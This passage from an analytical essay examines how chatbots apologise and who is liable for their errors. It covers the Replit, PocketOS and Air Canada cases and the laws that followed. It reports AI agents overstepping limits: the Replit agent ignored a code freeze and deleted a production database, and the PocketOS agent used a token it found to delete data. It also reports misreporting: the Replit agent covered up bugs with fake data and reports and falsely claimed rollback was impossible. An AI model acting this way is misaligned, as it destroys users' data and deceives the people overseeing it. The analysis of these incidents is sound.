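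Accepting blame on demand is therefore different from negotiating it, because in a negotiation either side might end up with some of the blame, depending on what each can show. Ashktorab and colleagues point out that a person whose apology doesn't satisfy the other will often push back, or ask what was wrong with it, until the two agree on what happened. They write that chatbots take responsibility for anything that displeases the user, so this exchange never happens. They didn't measure this, but the results of the sycophancy tests are consistent with it. The program in the Loebner conversation accused the judge when it had run out of other replies, and a sycophantic chatbot blames itself at the first sign of trouble, both without regard to what the other person did.

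Apologising to everyone who complains also makes an apology less useful to the people who deserve one. If the restaurant's line tells every such caller "I misheard you", the manager can't treat those words as evidence that it did. The apology then gives a caller who did say Tuesday no stronger claim to a refund than one who is making it up.

A better rule would base the response on what the user is in a position to know. If a caller says "No, Tuesday", the line should change the booking without argument, whatever she said the first time, because she knows when she wants to eat. If she insists that the restaurant opens on Mondays and it doesn't, the line should politely hold its position. If she disputes a charge, claiming she said Tuesday all along, it should check the recording. A chatbot that always agrees would be right in the first case, wrong in the second, and right in the third only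 by luck.

Training is part of the reason chatbots apologise too much, even when developers don't intend it. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Mahmood and colleagues cite research in which even unnecessary apologies between people increased trust.

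### What developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents describing how their models should behave, and the two companies start from different ideas of what a chatbot is.

The overview of OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool" for empowering users and developers. To limit the damage when the model understands a task but carries it out badly, OpenAI wants it to control side effects, avoid factual and reasoning errors, express uncertainty, and give users the information they need to decide for themselves. These measures are mostly preventive, and Shneiderman would approve of nearly all of them. The overview never mentions apologising or admitting a mistake. For requests that the model might misunderstand, such as "clean up my desktop", OpenAI wants it to ask clarifying questions, a remedy that comes from conversation rather than from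 tools.

Elsewhere, the Model Spec discourages excessive apologies and needless disclaimers, and it tells the model not to change its position just to agree with the user. The first rule favours the tool view, while a machine would need the second to defend its position in an argument.

OpenAI's rules for agents treat the machine as both a tool and a social actor. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added rules in September 2025 that an agent should prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. Reversibility was one of Shneiderman's principles in 1983, and it matters most for harm that an apology can't repair, such as a coding agent's deletion of a company's database that July. But in the same update, OpenAI compares the assistant to a consultant who may do only what the client has agreed to, and a client can blame a consultant. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified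 how the model should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Every TalkML system does something similar when it states its purpose.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one it wants its models "to pursue autonomously". This keeps responsibility for the larger aims with people, in line with the tool view. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, agrees in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the assistant is a tool for now, but adds that "if you think that this will always be true, you're the tool". He was writing about an earlier version, which made the same claim.

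Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, leans clearly towards the social-actor view. It asks Claude to care about the consequences of its actions, own its mistakes and learn from them, as an "ethically mature adult" would, but without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. It also lists honesty about one's mistakes among the standards of a good professional. This goes further than Wallis, whose booking line only had to talk about fault, because Anthropic wants Claude to behave as if it could be at fault.

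The warning against self-punishment is useful, since a long apology doesn't help a user who wants the right dosage. The hope that Claude will learn is harder to fulfil, because Anthropic would have to train the next version on what went wrong. The passage covers only mistakes that Claude has made. When a user wrongly accuses it, Claude has to rely on what Anthropic says elsewhere in the constitution about honesty and sycophancy.

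Neither company claims that its models always do what it asks. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced tests to measure how closely they follow it.

OpenAI's overview and Anthropic's passage on mistakes don't cover who should compensate a user for a loss, a question that came before a Canadian tribunal after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer. They also don't include a way for a chatbot's admission of error to reach someone who could act on it. If a chatbot tells a user that it got a dosage wrong, the company may never find out unless the user reports it or someone happens to read the conversation.

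## Replit, 2025: a coding agent deletes a database and confesses

In July 2025 a coding agent's admission of error did reach someone who could act on it, because the user posted it on X and the head of Replit, the company that made the agent, read it there. The user was Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for people starting software businesses. Replit's customers describe the program they want in ordinary language, and the agent writes, tests and publishes it. People call this vibe coding, and Replit advertised itself as the safest place to do it.

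At first Lemkin loved Replit. The AI Incident Database's *Report 5578* (2025), which reprints a story from the technology site The Register, quotes him calling it the most addictive app he had used since childhood. In three and a half days he spent $607.70 on top of his subscription. By the eighth day he was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, he had the agent write an apology email that day and found lies or half-truths in the apology too.

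He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. Programmers can enforce a freeze by locking the files, but Lemkin could only tell the agent about his. One of his directives read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SaaStr's own account links eleven warnings in capital letters to the freeze, while The Register links the same eleven to an order not to invent data, after the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

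On 17 July, judging by his posts the next day, the agent wiped the app's production database, which held the real data. It had run "npm run db:push", a command that changes a database's structure to match the program's code and can destroy data in the process.

### What the agent said

Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. It answered yes, listed what it had done and wrote, "This was a catastrophic failure on my part." He asked it to rate the damage out of 100, and it answered 95. When he pressed it for a reason, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", apparently because its database queries had come back empty.

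The confession reads well, but its details vary in quality.

| What the agent wrote | What the other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| It deleted the database without permission | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent deleted production data |
| The loss covered 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies | Lemkin's company gives the same figures, which appear in the agent's own message |
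| It had destroyed months of work | Lemkin had been building with Replit for about nine days, or just over 100 hours |
| Rollback could not restore the database | Rollback restored it |
| It "panicked" | Lemkin had no way to check this from the chat |

The agent's error about rollback could have done Lemkin the most harm. Replit's rollback feature returned a project to an earlier state, but the agent told him that it didn't cover databases and that all versions were gone. He tried it anyway and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit had already stated in its quick-start documentation that a rollback reversed database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's claim, and that all AIs "lie".

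The agent may not have been lying when it wrote that nothing could be saved. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Masad said the agent had no access to the proper internal documents. Without them, a model that had just read a log of the destruction might easily write that the data was lost for good.

News reports generally described the loss of a live company database. In Digital IT News' *A Vibe-coding Experiment Gone Wrong*, however, Lemkin says the app was full of data but not yet live. That makes the harm smaller than the headlines suggested, but the failure was just as serious, because the agent would have had the same access if customers had been using the app.

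The confession was a useful record of events because it named the command the agent ran and the rule it broke, but it assigned too little blame to everyone else. The agent wrote that the failure was its own, though Replit had given it direct access to the production data and kept test data and real data in a single database. In its account, SaaStr asks "Our fault?" and says it never imagined the two were the same. A machine good at negotiating blame would have told Lemkin that his freeze was only a chat message and that nothing in Replit enforced it, which would have been even more useful to know before the deletion.

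Lemkin saw the agent as both a tool and a social actor. "I understand Replit is a tool, with flaws like every tool," he wrote, and then asked how anybody could use it for real work if it ignored all orders. Replit had encouraged him to run his project by giving orders, which people don't usually give to a tool.

### What Replit changed

Masad replied publicly on 20 July that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces his post, in which he also promised Lemkin a refund. He announced or described four remedies:

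- **Separate databases.** Replit had begun giving each app one database for development and another for production, so that the agent could experiment without touching real data.
- **Restore.** Masad said that Replit already had backups and a one-click way to restore a whole project.
- **Documentation.** The agent would have to search Replit's own documents before answering questions about the product.
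- **A planning mode.** Users would be able to discuss the work with the agent while it could change nothing.

Three of these come from the tool view. They limit what the machine can do or let the user reverse it, and would work just as well if the agent had never apologised. Access to the documents, by contrast, improves what the agent tells people. With the manual, the agent would probably have suggested the rollback instead of ruling it out.

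Replit delivered most of this quickly. Its release notes, *August 1, 2025* (2025), say that the agent could now read the documentation and that a new display made it easier to tell the two databases apart. Replit (2025) introduced plan mode on 5 September. Anthropic had already added a plan mode to its Claude Code agent in June, as Tessl noted.

The separation has since become stricter. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. When a user publishes a new version, Replit flags database changes that could remove data, offers a trial run on a copy, and waits for the user's approval. But many of Replit's users aren't programmers, and someone who doesn't know what a column is may approve its removal. Even the managers in the organisation-chart experiment missed most of the planted errors.

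Lemkin responded to the changes with "Mega improvements - love it!", but his company noted that a planning mode wouldn't truly enforce a freeze. Planning mode lets a user talk to the agent safely without anything being built, while Lemkin had wanted the agent to keep building one part and leave the rest alone. On 20 July he had complained that nobody could enforce a freeze in such products, and seconds later the agent broke his latest one.

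Plan mode also depends on the user's words again. Replit says it no longer uses the switch that turned the mode on, because its models can now recognise when a request needs a plan. Users who want a plan without any changes should say so explicitly. This is more convenient, and current models probably follow such instructions better than the agent of July 2025 did. But Lemkin had also asked the agent not to change anything, and it did so anyway. The lock on the production database therefore matters more now, because it works however the model interprets the user's words.

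### Why "I panicked" may not be the reason

When Lemkin asked why it had happened, the model generated its answer as it generates any text, by predicting what should come next in the conversation. That conversation contained his instructions, a log of commands, some empty query results and an accusing question, but no record of what had led the model to run that command. A model may recover some of that information when it processes the log again, but its answer need not be based on it. In text written by people, an accusation like Lemkin's is often followed by an excuse, and panic is a common one. Tom's Hardware commenter edzieba made the same point, noting that the training text includes "plenty of excuses for failures".

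Programmers routinely run commands like this one after changing their code, so the agent may simply have run it at the usual point and given the freeze too little weight. One could test the two explanations by replaying the session many times, sometimes with empty query results and sometimes with full ones. If the agent ran the command equally often in both cases, neither the empty results nor any reaction to them caused it.

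Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what produced the answer. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, note that earlier studies often found models' explanations of themselves unfaithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives two reasons to expect this. Asking a model to explain a decision may change that decision, and the model's tendency to please users can produce a coherent but misleading reason. Both problems apply when a furious user asks a model why it did something.

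Other evidence is more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had one model predict another's behaviour, with and without the second model's explanation of itself. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, though even for the best models they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

Better models alone may not solve the problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text to change their own verdict on it, which a model can do reliably only if it can identify what its verdict depends on. Larger models did much better. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no clear trend among the leading companies' models, and suggests that size stops helping past a modest level of ability. Training may do more. Doi and colleagues trained models on explanations likely to be faithful, and the improvement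 showed signs of carrying over to tasks outside the training.

These experiments mostly concern ordinary answers, which a researcher can test by changing the question and asking again. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) comes closer to Lemkin's position. The researchers asked six leading models to match pieces of writing to their writers' ages, then revealed the correct answers and asked each model to explain its reasoning. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. One model used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, and in the passages the researchers read, it was criticising its own reasoning.

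The models were remarkably ready to take the blame, even though the text itself can mislead in this task. Some teenagers write like adults, and that would sometimes be a fair explanation for the error. The researchers call the pattern "confession without correction", although they didn't test whether a model did any better on a second attempt in the same conversation. The Replit agent's confession is therefore weak evidence of fault, like the apologies of a chatbot that gives in to every complaint.

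### What a spoken report is good for

It can still help for an agent to speak up. A preview works well for one booking on one card, but a coding agent may run hundreds of commands in a session, and some consequences don't show in any plan. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September 2026. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction looks like a folder but points to another folder, so a program that empties it carelessly can delete files elsewhere. A user who saw "delete this temporary folder" in a plan would probably have approved it.

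Users need to hear about such an accident quickly, because the option to undo it often expires. On Replit's Core plan, according to Replit's *Data recovery*, users can return the production database to any point in the past seven days, so someone who learns of a deletion on the eighth day is too late. An agent that writes "I broke something" as soon as it happens helps the user, whether or not the reasons it gives are reliable. In July 2026 a Claude Opus 5 agent confused a production database with a test one. Its report, which Antipov (2026) gives in Russian in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, translates as "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." Backups saved only part of the data.

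A plain on-screen notice with the time, the command and an undo button could raise the same alarm. A conversational agent also lets the user ask questions, such as which tables are gone and whether the backups are intact. The agent should answer by checking the system and showing what it found. Lemkin's agent did neither when it made its claim about rollback, and according to published accounts it confirmed the deletion only after he asked.

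### PocketOS, April 2026

Nine months after Lemkin's experience, a coding agent deleted the production data of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in nine seconds. The company's founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with a Claude Opus model. The agent found an access token, in effect a password for programs, in a file and used it to tell Railway, the company that hosted the data, to delete the storage volume. Crane wrote in a post, saved on Readwise, that Railway stored the backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too. The newest copy he could recover was three months old.

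Railway recovered the data, and its remedy was again to allow undo. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog that people who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to change their minds, while a program that sent the same instruction directly deleted the volume immediately and permanently. Railway had designed the delay for people using the website, but the agent sent its instruction directly. The 48-hour delay now applies to both routes. Railway is also working on narrower permissions, according to a summary on daily.dev, and offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens.

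Crane complained that he never had to type DELETE to confirm. That step would stop a tired person, but an agent already trying to delete the volume could have typed the word itself. A confirmation protects people only if it goes to a person through a channel the agent can't use.

The technical response was much the same as Replit's, but the argument over blame was wider. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), reports that Crane held Cursor and Claude Opus responsible, while much of the internet blamed Crane. He had left a powerful token where an agent could read it. But he had created it for routine work on domain names, and wrote that he would never have stored it if he had known it could also delete production data. Only Railway could have made the token's permissions clear or issued one that couldn't delete that data.

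## Air Canada's chatbot and the law on blaming the machine

People argued about PocketOS in public posts, with nobody responsible for settling the matter, but Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada went to a tribunal that had to decide who would pay. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a nine-page decision on a small claim by one member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Christopher Rivers.

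Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot wrongly replied that people who had "already travelled" could still get the reduction if they sent in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out requests made after the journey.

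Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an employee estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way, in Canadian dollars. Moffatt paid $794.98 to fly out and $845.38 to fly back, then applied for the reduction on 17 November and pursued it by email for almost three months. On 8 February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt didn't accept.

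Much of this is what a user would want after an error. The complaint reached somebody who could act on it, and that person admitted the mistake. But Air Canada still refused to pay after it found out what went wrong.

### The airline's argument

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that although a chatbot is interactive, it is still part of the airline's website, and the airline is responsible for all the information there.

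The "separate legal entity" phrase is therefore Rivers's paraphrase. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, quotes a BBC report that attributes the phrase to the airline. The airline's actual argument was broader and stranger, because it would also cover wrong information from human staff. It reads like a contract clause, and Air Canada did rely on its contract terms elsewhere in the case. So the best-known example of a company blaming its AI may have begun with an employee using standard wording clumsily.

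Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, meaning careless false statements that cause loss to people who rely on them. Moffatt had to establish five things:

- The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care. Rivers found that it did, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
- The statement was untrue or misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted it.
- The airline had been careless. Rivers found that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.
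- Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another wasn't.
- Relying on it had cost Moffatt money. Rivers accepted that Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full fare.

The finding of carelessness has the least support. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, so Rivers had no evidence of how it was built or tested. He pointed out only that the airline hadn't explained why customers should trust the page more than the chatbot. Other companies therefore can't tell from the decision how much testing would count as reasonable care. An airline that had checked its chatbot against hundreds of questions about fares might have had a real defence.

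Lawyers have been cautious about the case for these reasons. In a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal isn't a court. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. That seems right, because Rivers treated the chatbot as a web page and so didn't need any new ideas about machines.

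Rivers awarded $650.88, which he calculated as the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the reduced fares with taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. Moffatt had calculated a claim of $880.36 before tax adjustments, and Rivers corrected this to $870.36. But Moffatt's subtraction was right, because the two tickets came to $1,640.36, not the $1,630.36 in the decision. Rivers also made a $10 error in adding up the reduced outbound fare. Both errors favoured the airline, and by Rivers's own figures the award should have been $670.88.

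### Four barriers to accountability

Nissenbaum (1996) named four barriers that stop people from answering for harm done through computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies them to systems that learn from data. It holds that people are accountable when they step forward to answer for harm they are to blame for, and that each barrier gives them a way to avoid doing so.

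The Therac-25 investigators found it hard to blame any one person, a problem known as "many hands". The same problem can arise when a company builds a chatbot on another firm's model with a third firm's software. Rivers avoided it by asking only who owed Moffatt a duty of care, which was the airline, whoever had built the chatbot. This helped Moffatt, but it gave nobody a reason to find out how the mistake got in.

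Nissenbaum uses the term "bugs" for the habit of treating software errors as natural hazards that nobody can help. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because machine-learning systems make some errors even when they work as intended. In their example, the developers of a skin cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent could describe every wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6 per cent. An airline could similarly argue that it took reasonable care because its chatbot answers 99 questions in 100 correctly. Air Canada gave no such figure, so Rivers didn't have to consider one.

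Nissenbaum described blaming the computer itself as a barrier to accountability, which she called the computer as scapegoat. She compared it to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since a bullet causes the injury but has no intentions. Rivers understood Air Canada to be making this excuse, and he rejected it.

"Ownership without liability" means that companies own and profit from software but use their terms of service to deny responsibility for it. The tribunal didn't really test this barrier. Air Canada claimed protection under its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but didn't supply the relevant part, and Rivers refused to consider terms he hadn't seen. An airline that supplied its terms might have had more success with this defence.

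### Laws against the excuse

Utah legislators were already trying to stop businesses from blaming their chatbots when Rivers made his decision. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Who's to blame if a chatbot tells a lie?* (2024), published five days earlier, described their bill as an effort to hold the business behind a chatbot responsible for it. California and the European Union have since passed laws that rule out similar excuses.

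| Law | Applies from | What a company can't argue | What it can still argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act | 2024 | That generative AI made the false statement or did the forbidden act | That it didn't break the consumer law in question |
| California's AB 316 | 1 January 2026 | That the AI caused the harm autonomously | That nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was also at fault |
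| EU Product Liability Directive | Products sold after 8 December 2026 | That it took reasonable care, or that a contract excludes its liability | That the product wasn't defective, or that nobody could have discovered the defect |

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) covers only consumer-protection laws that one state agency enforces. Those laws treat a false statement about a customer's rights as a deceptive practice if the seller makes it "knowingly or intentionally". Air Canada probably didn't know in November 2022 what its chatbot was telling people, although it did by the following February. In a case like this, the act would stop a company from blaming its chatbot, but it leaves open whether the state must still show that somebody at the company knew what the chatbot was saying.

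California's law is broader because it applies to civil claims against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI. In its analysis of the bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee found no defendant who had succeeded with the autonomy defence, so the law is mostly a precaution. The technology trade group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read it as banning all evidence about how an AI had behaved. Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to address this kind of concern. The final text, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity".

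The exception for foreseeability matters because a Californian company can no longer say that its AI acted on its own, but it can still say that nobody could have foreseen its chatbot's answer. That defence is close to Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. A court would have to ask what the company should have foreseen. Few companies could have predicted the exact sentence about 90 days, but any company could predict that a chatbot will sometimes get a refund policy wrong.

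The law also allows blame to be shared, though apparently only among people and organisations. If a car rental firm sued PocketOS in California over its lost bookings, PocketOS couldn't argue that the agent acted alone, but it could point to Railway's over-powerful token and Cursor's safeguards. Managers in the organisation-chart experiment gave an AI tool a share of the accountability. Under AB 316, a jury would presumably have to give that share to somebody else.

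The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further, but for fewer kinds of harm. It treats software as a product, and an injured person has to prove that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A company that puts its own name on a product counts as its manufacturer, even if another firm made it.

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts its name on a chatbot that runs on another company's model. The chatbot recommends too high a dose, and a patient ends up in hospital and loses €10,000 in earnings. If the model was the source of the defect, she can claim the whole sum from either company, and the one that pays can try to recover money from the other. A doctor's mistake that made things worse wouldn't reduce her claim, but her own carelessness could. The court can order the companies to disclose evidence. If the technology's complexity makes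 the defect excessively difficult to prove, she may only have to show that a defect was likely. All this assumes that a wrong answer makes a chatbot "defective", which courts have yet to decide under the new rules.

These provisions address several of Nissenbaum's concerns. The patient needn't work out which of many hands was at fault, and the pharmacy's terms of service can't take away her claim. The directive also covers machines that keep learning. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from software that the manufacturer still controls. It can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence is narrower than claiming that an error was unpredictable, because people in the field already know that language models sometimes invent things.

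However, the directive would not have helped Moffatt, because it covers death and injury, damage to property that isn't purely for professional use, and the loss of private data. A person who has lost only money has to rely on other national laws. The founders who lost business data to coding agents couldn't use the directive either. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which would have made it easier to prove fault in such claims, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU's AI Act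 was enough.

Van Sparrentak's comparison of chatbots to chargers applies the tool view to law. The comparison works well when a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, but it fits less clearly when a chatbot makes a promise, because a charger can't make one.

### Who makes a chatbot's promises?

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher Guido Löhr argues that promises leave a gap that compensation can't fill. The paper starts from the idea that speaking creates obligations to particular people. If I promise to mow your lawn and don't, I have let you down personally, and you can demand an explanation that a passer-by can't. People also describe chatbots as stating, promising and apologising, because they have no other words for what chatbots do. But a chatbot doesn't seem able to owe anyone anything, so if the company doesn't have the obligation either, nobody does.

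Many philosophers hold that the company or its engineers speak through the chatbot. Philip Nickel thinks it is absurd to hold a computer to a promise, and Winograd and Flores took a similar view. Löhr accepts this view for simple assistants. For example, if you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes you the chocolate and an apology.

Löhr thinks the answer fails for a future assistant that keeps learning in its owner's home. In his example, the assistant promises to buy a new product as soon as it comes out, and then doesn't. Amazon's technicians find that the program is working properly and can't tell why it forgot. The manual had warned that the assistant would need about a year to learn. He concludes that Amazon isn't responsible for the broken promise, and that we must either extend the idea of responsibility to such machines or admit that we don't know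 what they are doing when they talk.

*Moffatt* counts against part of this argument. Löhr's gap arises because the company can't control or predict what the machine will say, but Rivers asked whether the airline had taken care and whether a customer could reasonably rely on the chatbot's answer, not whether Air Canada could have predicted it. People can have obligations to others without controlling every word said on their behalf, as employers do when their staff talk to customers.

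But the case is only a partial answer. The chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, which makes it more like Löhr's simple assistant. Rivers held the airline liable for an inaccurate statement, not a broken promise, although Moffatt ended up with roughly the discount the chatbot had described.

Löhr's example also depends heavily on the manual, which told buyers to expect a year of mistakes. Amazon escapes because of a term it wrote itself. This looks like Nissenbaum's ownership without liability, and a legislature could override it, as the EU has for injuries, without first deciding whether Alexa can make promises. The remaining gap is personal, since a refund from Amazon isn't an apology from whoever let you down. But people often accept substitutes for that apology. In Air Canada's case, the representative who admitted the "misleading words" hadn't written them.

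The case is more difficult when a general-purpose chatbot answers questions unrelated to its owner's business. The user who told Copilot that a wrong answer had cost them $130 had no dealings with Microsoft on that subject, as far as the conversation shows. A court would have to decide whether a company owes its users a duty of care for every question they might ask. Bender (2024), in *Meaning making with artificial agents*, asks what organisation would want to be accountable for text whose content it doesn't control, and advises companies to think about this before they let a machine generate text in their name.

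### What the machine should tell people

A machine can therefore take part in a conversation as if it were one of the speakers while the law treats it as its owner's tool. In *Moffatt*, the airline was responsible whether the chatbot was its tool or a kind of representative. But users may not know this, and none of the three laws requires a chatbot to tell them who is responsible for its mistakes.

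The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a business to tell customers that they are talking to an AI if they clearly ask, and protects it from penalties under that rule if its chatbot says so at the start and throughout. Bender regards this disclosure as the bare minimum. It keeps customers from mistaking the chatbot for a person, but it might also lead them to think the machine is partly responsible, since experiments suggest that the label "AI" is enough to make people assign a machine some of the responsibility. A notice that also names the owner would avoid this. The restaurant's booking line could open with "This is an automated line. The restaurant will honour any booking it confirms."

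The same applies to apologies. "I take full responsibility" is false when a chatbot writes it, because the chatbot can't pay a refund and the user can't sue it. The apology may also leave her satisfied when she has a good claim against the company. A better reply would say that the line booked Thursday by mistake and that the restaurant is responsible, and would tell her how to reach the manager.

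She will also need evidence. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the case might have gone differently without it. Someone who phones a booking line has no proof of what was said unless the company sends her a written copy. If she and a machine in Wallis's style agree on who was to blame, she may be unable to prove it after the call. A company could easily send a transcript, but it may not want to if it expects complaints.

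Air Canada's chatbot linked to the airline's policy page, which a tool designer would approve of because it let customers check the answer. The link didn't help Moffatt because he had no reason to suspect that the page and the chatbot disagreed. Bender similarly criticizes New York City's chatbot for legal questions, which made things up while pointing to the city's web pages, and says a search tool for those pages would have been better. Air Canada could have kept its chatbot and displayed the relevant sentence of the policy beside each answer, where a customer would have seen the contradiction.

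Companies may prefer to add a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes. Rivers thought customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another, but a prominent warning could make it less reasonable to rely on the chatbot, which would shift the cost of its errors to the customer. Users need to know both that an answer may be wrong and who pays if it is. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses from its AI agent. If so, the agent should tell customers this before spending their money.
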